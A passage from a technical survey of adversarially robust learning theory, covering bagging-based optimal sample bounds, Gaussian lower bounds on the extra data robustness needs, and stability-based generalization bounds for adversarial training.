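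The size of k depends on how many classifiers must vote, which in turn depends on the dual VC dimension, d\*. This dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, so d\* is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. Take two detectors that flag files with suspicion scores above 3 and above 5. A score of 4 triggers only the first, but no score triggers only the second, so d\* is 1 for threshold detectors. For linear classifiers, d\* is proportional to d. In the worst case it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

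A random selection of order d\* classifiers from the boosted vote preserves the majority at every entry, and each classifier came from order d examples. So k is of order d·d\*, and the learner needs about d·d\*/ε examples, ignoring logarithms, to reach a robust risk of ε. The computation is infeasible because the learner makes about n^d calls to RERM, which is 10⁴⁰ calls for 10,000 examples and d = 10.

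### The best learner for each perturbation set

The 2019 bound left open whether robust learning requires exponentially more examples than ordinary learning or whether the bound was loose. To address this question, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, constructed a learner that is optimal, up to constants, for every combination of class and perturbation set. In the realizable case, its worst-case expected robust risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples.

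The learner works on a graph whose nodes are the data sets of n examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets that differ in a single example if the differing examples have opposite labels and can be altered into the same input. When an evader presents that input, no learner can label it correctly for both data sets. For each edge, the learner must choose which data set to get right, and it chooses so that the largest number of errors on any one data set is as small as possible. Because the graph can be infinite, the learner is a tool for proofs rather than a practical algorithm. The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the VC dimension bounds it.

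They also examined local learners, which know the perturbation sets of the training examples but not of other inputs. Adversarial training is one example. In their counterexample, the inputs come in triples, each with a positive input, a negative one and one in between. For each triple, a coin toss decides whether an evader can reach the middle input from the positive input or from the negative one. A local learner must guess for every triple it has not seen, and for any sample size there is a perturbation set that gives it an expected robust risk of at least ⅙. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets needs no examples. But the counterexample relies on a class with infinite VC dimension. When the VC dimension is finite, the boosting learner and the learners that replaced it succeed with only local knowledge.

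### Bagging closes the gap

Two papers settled the question in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and a month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved independently that in the realizable case a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough for a robust risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary learning needs the same order. No bound that covers all perturbation sets can do better by more than a constant factor, because one possible perturbation set contains only x itself, and then the adversary can do nothing. For d = 10, the factor d·d\* in the old bound could reach 20,470, and the new bound replaces it with 10.

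Both papers use bagging, an old method that trains classifiers on many random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser's version draws each subsample with replacement from the first t training examples, where t is a random number between n/4 and n − 1, and trains a classifier on each one with RERM. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs.

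Voting helps because it changes what the evader has to find. Against a single classifier, the evader looks for that classifier's weak point. Against a vote, the evader needs one altered version that fools at least half of the members. Write f_S for the classifier that RERM returns on a sample S. On a given example (x, y), the two situations correspond to two different quantities:

- single classifier: the average over S of max over z in U(x) of 1[f_S(z) ≠ y]
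- vote: max over z in U(x) of the average over S of 1[f_S(z) ≠ y]

The first can stay large however big the samples are. Montasser's main lemma bounds the second, averaged over new examples. Its proof starts with a simpler adversary, who fixes in advance a rule φ that replaces each x with an altered version φ(x). Learning against a fixed rule is an ordinary learning problem. RERM makes no errors on the altered training examples, so its average error on new altered examples is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks, for each x, the version that fools the largest share of the classifiers RERM might return. That rule depends on the data distribution and on RERM, but not on any particular sample. The argument does not protect a single run of RERM, because an adversary who reacts to one trained classifier is not following a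 fixed rule.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a different kind of subsample and need only elementary counting to analyze it. Their binomial bagging tosses a fair coin for each training example, keeps the examples whose coins land heads, and runs RERM on them. The idealized version runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples and takes the majority vote.

Suppose some classifier in the class makes no robust error on a set of n examples. For each i, the vote is built from the other n − 1 examples, and the adversary attacks xᵢ. Let q be the number of examples on which the attack succeeds, and for each of them let zᵢ be an altered version of xᵢ that the vote misclassifies. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large n is.

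1. Consider one of the q examples. Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit it, and the classifiers from these subsets are exactly the ones that voted. The vote was wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of them were wrong there. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore produce a classifier that errs at zᵢ.
2. It follows that a subset's classifier errs, on average, at q/4 or more of the q points. Let g be the share of subsets whose classifiers err at q/5 points or more. The average is then at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5, which is possible only if g is at least 1/16.
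3. On q points, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers, provided q is at least d. This is Sauer's lemma, and e is 2.718…. Sharing out the subsets from step 2 among the patterns, some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 2ⁿ/(16·(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
4. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a classifier that is right on every altered version of xᵢ, including zᵢ. A subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit every example where the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets qualify.
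5. The count in step 3 cannot exceed the count in step 4, so 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

When d is at least 1, the last inequality fails at q = 60d, where the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side grows only as a power of q. Hence q is below 60d.

The perturbation set does not appear in the result. It is used only in step 4, where its size doesn't matter because RERM protects a training example against all of its altered versions at once. The same counting argument gives no guarantee for a single run of RERM. Removing one example leaves one classifier, which may well fail on the removed example, and this can happen for every i.

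This result extends to new data because the n training examples and one new example are n + 1 independent draws, and the new one is equally likely to be any of them. The expected robust risk of the vote is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, this bound is 0.6%. For the class of detectors with 10 million files, d is 1, and 1,000 examples give a bound of 6%, whereas the robust risk of a single proper solution averages 98%.

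A good average can still include a very bad result on an occasional sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri rule this out by building a separate vote on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, then taking a vote of these votes. This adds the log(1/δ) term.

### From a vote to an equilibrium

In the game, the second quantity in Montasser's comparison is the robust loss of a mixture, in which the learner draws one of the bagged classifiers at random for each incoming file instead of taking a vote. Montasser's argument bounds the average of this loss on new files by order d/n, up to a logarithm.

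In the realizable case, the mixture and an adversary's best response to it form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the population game, where ε is the mixture's population robust risk. The adversary cannot gain by changing its strategy, and the learner can gain at most ε because its loss cannot fall below zero. The mixture combines solutions to many subsampled training games, and each solution might fail on almost every new file if used alone.

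For some classes, the learner can go back to using a single classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, which is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority vote on every input where fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the class built from private weak points, k equals the number of detectors, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

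When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, theorists speak of the agnostic case, and a plain majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep the share of bagged classifiers that answer +1 and average it over votes built on between a third and two-thirds of the data. They use the last third to choose the threshold above which the learner answers +1. If v is the lowest population robust risk in the class, the result has a robust risk of at most

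v + C·[√(v·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n],

where C is a constant. An excess of ε therefore takes order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which again matches ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log² n on d.

The best single classifier, not the best mixture, sets the benchmark v. In the earlier number-line example, v is 1, so the agnostic guarantee is empty, even though a coin toss achieves ¾.

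### What the theorems need

Step 4 of the counting proof requires RERM to correctly classify every altered version of every training example. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because PGD can miss harmful perturbations of the training examples, and then the count no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting.

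Voting over all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser's learner needs on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM, which it can make in parallel, whereas boosting has to make its calls in sequence. This number cannot be reduced in general. For every d, Montasser constructed classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls can have a robust risk above ⅕ with probability at least ⅓, even with extra training examples. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls, while in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is optimal.

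The reason is that with fewer than d\* classifiers, there are always two inputs that the perfect classifier labels differently but to which each of the learner's classifiers gives the same label. The learner cannot tell which input should get which label, however it combines its classifiers. This lower bound applies to learners that can discover the details of the class only through RERM calls. For many familiar classes, d\* is much smaller. It is proportional to d for linear classifiers and polynomial in d for networks of simple threshold units.

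For large networks, the main obstacle is the size of d, which is usually at least on the order of the number of weights. If d is 1 million and the sample is the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 60d/(n + 1) is about 1,200, which is useless as a bound on a risk that never exceeds 1. Lowering it to 10% would take 600 million images. A sharper constant would help, but no constant can make a worst-case bound useful when d is far larger than n, since ordinary learning has the same lower bound.

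The equality with ordinary learning also concerns only the worst distribution for each problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution, such as certain mixtures of Gaussians.

### Larger and unknown perturbation sets

One run of RERM is enough if it is acceptable to train on somewhat larger perturbations than the evader can use. In tolerant learning, the adversary may move an input by up to r, but the benchmark is the best classifier in the class against moves of up to (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, gave a simple learner for this problem that, in the realizable case, runs RERM once with the larger radius. It then gives each new input the label that the resulting classifier assigns to most of a small ball around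 that input. In the three-file example, this would erase the private weak points, since an isolated error never has a majority in its neighbourhood.

Smoothing is still an improper step, and Ashtiani and colleagues proved that such a step cannot be avoided in general, because proper learning can fail even with tolerance for classes of VC dimension 1 and Euclidean balls. Their sample size is linear in d but also grows with the number of inputs, p, through a factor of about p·log(1 + 1/γ), which is about 1,900 for 784 pixels and a tolerance of 10%. Montasser's bound removes this factor in the realizable case but requires on the order of d\* runs of RERM instead of one.

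All of these learners need to know U(x), at least for the training examples. Ashtiani and colleagues regard this as a major drawback of the theory, because a learner cannot realistically know the perturbation set. An antivirus vendor, for example, has no complete list of the ways to disguise a file. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can do if it has only an attack tool. A perfect tool takes a classifier and an example, and either returns an altered version that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists.

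With a perfect attack tool, a class is robustly learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner may have to make when an opponent presents inputs one at a time and reveals each label after the learner guesses it. It can be far larger than the VC dimension. Threshold detectors have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite if suspicion scores can be any real number, because the opponent can always choose a new score between the highest one known to be harmless and the lowest one known to be malicious, and then declare the guess wrong. No finite number of calls to the attack tool is therefore enough for every perturbation set. But for a vendor who knows the perturbation set, threshold detectors are among the easiest classes to learn.

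Real attack tools are imperfect, but Montasser and colleagues showed that a learner can still achieve low error against future attacks by the same tool, using a number of examples and calls to the tool roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension. The guarantee requires that the tool does not adapt over time, so it does not cover an evader who studies the finished detector and changes methods. For that situation, they analysed a learner that keeps updating after release. Each successful attack reveals an altered file that the learner can add to its data, and the Littlestone dimension again limits how many attacks can succeed in total. The learner's strategy in that game is a procedure for responding to attacks, so it need not commit to a fixed classifier before the evader moves.

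## How much extra data robustness needs for particular distributions

In the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. But a vendor faces a single distribution, and on that distribution one kind of learning can need far fewer examples than the other. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved such a gap for a problem that can be learned from one example when there is no adversary. Below, d is again the number of inputs, and r is the attack radius, the most the adversary may change any one input.

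### Two Gaussian classes

In their model, the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. Examples labelled +1 have mean vector θ, and those labelled −1 have mean −θ. The length of θ is √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. Each coordinate of an example has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, a single coordinate therefore gives almost no information about the label, although all the coordinates together determine it.

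Schmidt and colleagues proved three results:

- **Ordinary learning.** If σ is at most about d^(1/4)/11, one example (x, y) is enough. The linear classifier with weights y·x has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- **Robust learning, upper bound.** If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, averaging y·x over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability once n reaches 64r²√d. This holds for r between d^(−1/4)/4 and ¼, and for smaller r one example is enough.
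- **Robust learning, lower bound.** Draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. If n is at most r²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the lower bound is of order r²√d/ln d, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm and the constants, but the constants are far apart. At σ = d^(1/4)/32, the lower bound is r²√d/(8,192 ln d). The theorems therefore give the growth of the data requirement with d much more precisely than its size.

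### Why the learner fails

For the learner that averages, each weight is the true coordinate of θ plus noise of size σ/√n. On an ordinary example, the true parts add up to a score of about d in favour of the correct label, and the noise mostly cancels because it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The adversary prevents this cancellation by pushing every input against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the weights, that sum is about 0.8·d·σ/√n. The score then still favours the correct label only if n exceeds roughly 0.64r²σ², which is of order r²√d.

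A cleverer learner cannot avoid the problem, because the sample does not locate θ precisely enough. The proof goes as follows:

1. Given the sample, the best estimate of θ is a vector m, the sample average shrunk towards zero. Its coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ².
2. As far as anyone can tell from the sample, a new +1 example comes from a Gaussian centred at m, and a new −1 example comes from a Gaussian of the same shape centred at −m.
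3. If no coordinate of m exceeds r, the adversary may subtract m from every +1 example and add m to every −1 example. Both classes then follow the same Gaussian centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
4. The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size. The attack is therefore available as long as n is below roughly r²σ²/(2 ln d). The published constant of 8 leaves some slack.

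This adversary uses one perturbation per class and needs to know only the sample, not the classifier. Voting over bagged classifiers, which helps when each classifier has its own weak points, gives no protection against it. Schmidt and colleagues note that the bound also covers a change in the data in which the class means move by up to r per input and nobody tampers with individual examples.

### The bound at the size of an image

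Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the lower bound in a form that is easier to compare with ordinary learning. They set σ² = √(n₀d), where n₀ is a number of examples with which averaging reaches an ordinary error of at most ⅓ when d is large enough. Every learner then has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

n ≤ n₀ · r²√(d/n₀)/(8 ln d).

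For n₀ = 1 and r = ½, the right-hand side is √d/(32 ln d). The table compares it with the number of examples averaging needs when the mean vector is all ones, calculated from the error formulas of Carmon and colleagues.

| Inputs per example | Lower bound for any learner | Averaging, 1% ordinary error | Averaging, 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.22 | 6 | about 62 |
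| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 1.02 | 6 | about 140 |
| 100 million | 17 | 6 | about 2,200 |

At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the lower bound is below one example, so it is uninformative. It exceeds n₀, the number of examples ordinary learning needs, only above about 145,000 input dimensions if n₀ = 1, and about 30 million if n₀ = 100. The bound is weak partly because it uses a simplified formula. For 100 million input dimensions, the original formula still gives a robust error above 49% with 60 examples.

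Averaging needs many more examples to be robust, even where the lower bound is vacuous. On CIFAR-sized inputs it needs about ten times as many examples for 1% robust error as for 1% ordinary error, and the ratio grows to several hundred at 100 million inputs. Another learner might need fewer, so the number of examples robustness requires lies between the values in the second and last columns. Carmon and colleagues proved that the extra examples don't need labels.

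The failure is entirely excess robust risk. With 3,072 input dimensions and r = ½, a classifier that knew θ to be all ones would have a robust error of about 0.01%. The population game therefore has a good solution, but the sample is too small for the learner to find it.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

Changing the distribution can remove the need for extra data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every input is +1 or −1, and θ is a vector of such signs. In an example labelled y, the i-th input equals y·θᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −y·θᵢ otherwise. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for 1% ordinary error.

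Robustness is hard for linear classifiers in this model. A linear score averages at most 2τ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the adversary can lower it by r times that sum. Once r exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has. For smaller r, a linear learner's expected robust error stays above ½ − γ until it has on the order of r²γ²d/ln(d/γ) examples. With r close to τ, this is again about √d, ignoring logarithms. The explicit constants are even weaker than in the Gaussian case. With τ as small as the 1% guarantee allows, r = τ and γ = 0.1, the bound does not reach one example until d is around 800 trillion.

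A simple non-linear step avoids all of this. Before classifying, the learner replaces each input with +1 if it is at least zero and with −1 otherwise. An adversary with r below 1 cannot push an input across zero, so the step recovers the original example exactly. Robust error then equals ordinary error, and one example is enough.

The model resembles MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of networks trained on MNIST, and the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

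### Why the worst-case theorems still hold

The 2026 theorems on bagging show that robust and ordinary learning need the same order of examples in the worst case. For linear classifiers, which have a VC dimension of about d, that is order d examples for a fixed error. The Gaussian model is consistent with this result even though it has a gap of order √d, because ordinary learning needs one example there and robust learning needs order √d, both within the worst-case limit.

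The worst-case limit still applies, so when some linear classifier is almost perfectly robust, robust learning to a fixed error needs at most order d examples. That is at most order d times as many as ordinary learning needs. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues listed as an open question whether order d examples are enough to learn a halfspace against a test-time adversary. The same year, Cullina and colleagues proved that they are, in the halfspace theorem described earlier.

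### Rates close to the optimum

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues concerns how much data a learner needs before it beats guessing. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied how quickly the excess error shrinks as the data grows beyond that point. They allowed correlated noise and any perturbation set that is closed, convex and symmetric around zero.

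In their analysis, the adversary's strongest attack moves each class as a whole towards the other, using the allowed shift that leaves the means closest together relative to the noise. Let s be the distance that remains between the means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds s/2. For the best learner, the excess robust risk on the hardest Gaussian problem with a given s is of order

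e^(−s²/8) · d/n,

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. Ordinary learning has the same rate when its own means are s apart. The adversary therefore costs as much as a weaker signal would.

For example, suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, the means are at distance 3 from zero, and the adversary can move each example by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The separation s falls from 6 to 4, and the factor e^(−s²/8) grows about twelvefold, so the learner needs about twelve times as many examples for the same excess error. The lowest achievable error also rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, however much data the learner has.

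How the signal is spread over the inputs matters as much as its strength. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally difficult without an adversary. In one, the mean is 6/√d in each of the d inputs, and in the other it is 6 in a single input and zero elsewhere. An adversary that can change every input by 6/√d erases the first signal, so the best robust error is ½, but it hardly affects the second when d is large.

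The same effect keeps plain averaging from reaching the lowest possible robust error, however many examples it receives. Suppose there are 50 inputs with noise of standard deviation 1 and r = 0.1, where one input has mean 1.1 and the other 49 have mean 0.1. The adversary can cancel the 49 weak inputs, so the best classifier ignores them and has a robust error of 15.9%. Averaging keeps using them and levels off at 19.9%. Dan and colleagues saw this plateau in simulations. Their method estimates the mean and the noise covariance, works out the adversary's best shift, and builds the classifier for the shifted classes. It must invert the estimated covariance, which requires more examples than inputs, so the result does not apply to samples of order √d.

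### When more data raises ordinary error

Two papers report that more training data can make a robustly trained classifier worse, as measured by its loss on unperturbed test data. This loss is a different quantity from population robust risk. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares the loss on unperturbed data under robust and standard training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) follows it under robust training alone.

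Their main theorems use Gaussian classes and the loss −y(w·x), with every weight between −W and W. RERM can then treat each input separately. It averages y times the input over the sample and compares the size of this average with r. If the average is larger, the weight goes to the limit, W or −W. If it is smaller, the adversary could more than cancel the input, and the best weight is zero. The formula in both papers instead gives such an input a full weight of the wrong sign, and correcting it changes some of the conclusions:

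- Min and colleagues describe a medium-strength adversary under which ordinary loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. With the corrected weights, ordinary loss always falls when r is below every input's mean, so this pattern disappears for the linear loss.
- When r is above every mean, ordinary loss does eventually rise with more data, as Min and colleagues state.
- The difference that Chen and colleagues studied still widens and then closes when r is below every mean, and it widens forever when r is above them all. Its limit in that case is half the published value.

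When a single input has mean 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, with r = 1.5 and W = 1, the adversary can more than cancel the input, so the robust choice is to ignore it. With two examples, the sample average exceeds 1.5 in absolute value about 40% of the time, and the learner then uses the input. With 100 examples this almost never happens. Going from two to 100 examples raises the expected ordinary loss from −0.32 to −0.006 and lowers the excess robust risk from 0.28 to 0.003. More data brings the learner closer to the equilibrium of the population game, where it ignores the input even though the input would be useful without an adversary.

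Min and colleagues also proved a version for a loss that counts errors. Their data lie in N columns, each with a +1 point slightly above a horizontal axis and a −1 point equally far below it. The classifier sets a cut-off height for each column, as close to the axis as the training data allow, and the adversary can move a point by more than the distance between the column's two points. In a column the learner has not seen, the cut-off stays on the axis, so both points are classified correctly without an attack and wrongly under one. Once a column appears in the sample, the learner protects one class by moving the cut-off past the other class's point, and so gets one of the two points right, with or without an attack. With 100 columns and 100 examples, the expected ordinary error is about 32%, up from 0 with no data, while the expected robust error has fallen from 100% to about 68%.

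In simulations with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, Min and colleagues found that ordinary loss rose with more data at r = 0.7, although the class means were 1 in each input. This is a problem for a vendor whose customers mostly handle undisguised files, but it is not evidence that the robust solution fails to generalize to new data.

### Flipped bits and a different definition of error

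Thresholding works because the adversary can only change each input slightly. But many spam and malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a certain word, and an attacker can flip those. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

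That does not contradict the theorems on bagging, because Gourdeau and colleagues define robust error differently. They compare the classifier's answer on an altered input z with the correct label of z, while the robust loss used so far compares it with the label of the original x. Under their definition, the learner may need to know the labels of inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose two labelling rules agree on x but disagree on a neighbour one flip away. If the distribution produces only x, no sample can show which rule is correct, and if the learner chooses the wrong one, the adversary can cause an error by moving to the neighbour.

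They also considered rules that flag an input exactly when it has every feature on a certain list. When all inputs are equally likely, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the adversary can flip on the order of log d bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log d. Gourdeau and co-authors proved in a 2022 paper on decision lists that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the number of flips.

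Suppose there are two possible rules, each with its own list of 20 features, and an adversary with 10 flips. A random input satisfies a given rule about once in a million, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain only unflagged inputs. Yet about 59% of inputs have at least 10 of the 20 features on the list, so the adversary can make them satisfy the rule. A classifier that never flags anything therefore has a robust error of about 59% under the definition of Gourdeau and colleagues, but only about one in a million under the definition based on the original label. The original label is appropriate for evasion when U(x) contains only variants that still do their damage, so these lower bounds do not apply to the malware game described earlier.

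### From stylized distributions to real data

The Gaussian model alone shows that a sample large enough for accurate ordinary classification can be too small for any algorithm to learn a robust classifier. A network's vulnerability therefore doesn't prove that its training method was poor. Schmidt and colleagues also show that any family of distributions that can simulate the Gaussian model is at least as hard to learn robustly.

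We can't infer from this model how many images or files a real detector needs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have much less noise relative to the signal than the model does. Their lower bound also averages over random values of θ, so it applies to learners that must do well on most of them. A real learner has to succeed on only one distribution, and it may start with useful knowledge, such as a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about how nearby pixels are related.

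Real data can still test the model's qualitative predictions. The thresholding experiments are the best such test here, because the theory predicted both that thresholding would help on MNIST and that it would not help on data that are far from binary. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence. The network described earlier had about 87% ordinary accuracy on test images, but its robust accuracy was about 49 points lower on test images than on training images. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, and so could a training algorithm that picks a poor solution among the many that fit the sample. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the amount of data and the algorithm separately.

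## Guarantees that depend on the training algorithm

Uniform convergence bounds must hold for every classifier in a class, including many that no training run would return. Stability proofs instead analyze one training algorithm and bound how much its output depends on any single example. If swapping one training file for another barely changes the detector, the detector can't be relying on the quirks of individual files, so it should do about as well on new files as on the training files.

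### From stability to a small gap

Call an algorithm s-stable if replacing any one of its n training examples changes the robust loss on any given file by at most s, on average over the algorithm's own randomness. The robust generalization gap is then at most s on average over samples. The proof uses one spare example, drawn from D like the rest:

1. Train ĥ on the n examples. For each i, also train a classifier ĥᵢ on the sample in which the spare replaces example i.
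2. Example i is new to ĥᵢ, so the robust loss of ĥᵢ on it equals, on average, the population robust risk of ĥᵢ. This is also the average population robust risk of ĥ, because both classifiers come from n independent draws.
3. The robust loss of ĥ on example i, averaged over all i, is the training robust risk of ĥ.
4. The training samples of ĥ and ĥᵢ differ in one example, so their robust losses on example i differ by at most s on average.

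The proof can treat the robust loss like any other function of a classifier and one example because an evasion adversary attacks each example separately.

A detector that ignores its training data is perfectly stable, so stability alone does not guarantee low robust risk. On average, the excess robust risk is at most the gap plus the optimization error, which is the amount by which ĥ's training robust risk exceeds the minimum.

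### How the adversary makes gradient descent less stable

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a training example and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers its loss. In 2016, Hardt, Recht and Singer analysed SGD by comparing runs on two samples of n examples that differ in one example. Most steps use an example that both samples contain. If the loss is convex and smooth (its gradient changes gradually with the weights), these steps never move the runs further apart. About one step in n uses the example that differs, which can push the runs apart by up to 2Lα, where α is the step size and L is the steepest slope of the loss. After T steps the weights differ by at most 2LαT/n on average, so the generalization gap is at most 2L²αT/n.

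The adversary's maximization makes a smooth loss non-smooth. Take a linear classifier with a single input x, a weight w and the loss −y·w·x. An adversary that can move x by up to r adds r|w| to the loss. When w passes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the adversary reverses the direction in which it moves x, and the gradient jumps by 2r. Two training runs with almost equal weights can therefore update them in different directions on the same example.

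Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bounded the effect of these jumps. If M is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the input changes, the jump is at most 2Mr. Each step can therefore add 2Mrα to the distance between the runs, even when both use the same example. For convex losses, the average gap satisfies

gap ≤ 2LMrαT + 2L²αT/n.

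The first term grows with the perturbation size and the number of steps but does not depend on n. If L and M are both 1 and r is 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, the first term is larger than the second once n exceeds 32. With 50,000 images, it is about 1,600 times as large. The bound for non-convex losses has a similar term.

When a standard bound on the optimization error is added, the total first falls and then rises as T increases. Xiao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting and of why early stopping helps. Even at the best stopping time, the total exceeds 2D√(2LMr) for any sample size, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. When they trained networks at a fixed learning rate with radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy declined faster at the larger radii, which is consistent with the formula.

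The gap itself can be smaller than the first term. Suppose a network has a fixed number of weights, all bounded, and its loss changes gradually with them. A fine grid over the weights then reduces the problem to finitely many classifiers, as it did for mixtures of two classifiers. The gap therefore goes to zero as n grows, however long training lasts, although the grid is far too large to give useful numbers for a real network. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for some convex losses with such jumps, the weights of two runs drift apart by at least the order of Mrα√T. But weights can drift apart without making performance on new data worse, so the first term reflects a limit of stability proofs for SGD.

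Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had earlier used a general bound for convex losses that are not smooth, in which the distance between the runs grows like Lα√T + LαT/n. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so it can't explain why stronger attacks produce larger gaps. It is still the tighter of the two bounds for long runs, after about 250 steps with L = M = 1 and r = 8/255, ignoring constants.

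### An algorithm without the extra term

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed the term by changing the algorithm. They introduce a second set of weights u and minimize

R̂(w) + (p/2)·‖w − u‖²

over both w and u. Setting u equal to w makes the penalty vanish, so the best classifiers are the same as before. The algorithm alternates between improving w for a fixed u and moving u part of the way towards w.

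For convex losses, the penalty makes the objective curve upward at a rate of at least p around its lowest point. Replacing one example changes the slope by at most 2L/n, so the best w moves by at most 2L/(np), even if the gradient is discontinuous. The updates to u follow the gradient of a smooth function. If the algorithm finds each w accurately enough, the gap is of order L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, as in ordinary training.

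A version of the result covers networks, where moving u towards w amounts to keeping a running average of the weights. In experiments, the method reduced robust overfitting but left a substantial gap, which the paper attributes to the limited sample. This suggests that both the algorithm and the amount of data matter, but the paper separates their effects using terms of an upper bound, so it does not measure how much each contributes.

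The same reasoning gives usable numbers for linear classifiers. Suppose u is fixed at zero, so that the penalty becomes (p/2)·‖w‖², and the loss is convex with a slope of at most 1. In a two-class problem with 60,000 images of the MNIST format and r = 0.1, a perturbed image has length at most 30.8, so L = 30.8. With p = 0.25, the average gap is at most 2L²/(pn) = 0.13. The penalty adds at most another 0.13 relative to any weight vector of length 1, so the average excess over the best such vector is at most about 0.25. The Rademacher bound was 0.27 for the gap alone, though it held with 95% confidence and not just on average.

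### The sign function in PGD

Most of these analyses assume that the adversary finds the worst perturbation or one close to it. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) allows any attack during training and any other attack for measuring the risk. Its bound depends on each attack's expansiveness, which is how far the perturbed input moves per unit of change in the weights, ignoring very small changes.

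Standard PGD has poor expansiveness because, for each pixel, it keeps only the sign of the gradient and takes a full step in that direction. If a small change in the weights turns a pixel's gradient from 0.0001 to −0.0001, the step for that pixel reverses.

When the measuring attack has bounded expansiveness, the bound has the form

gap ≤ (C/n)·(1 + a + a² + … + a^T),

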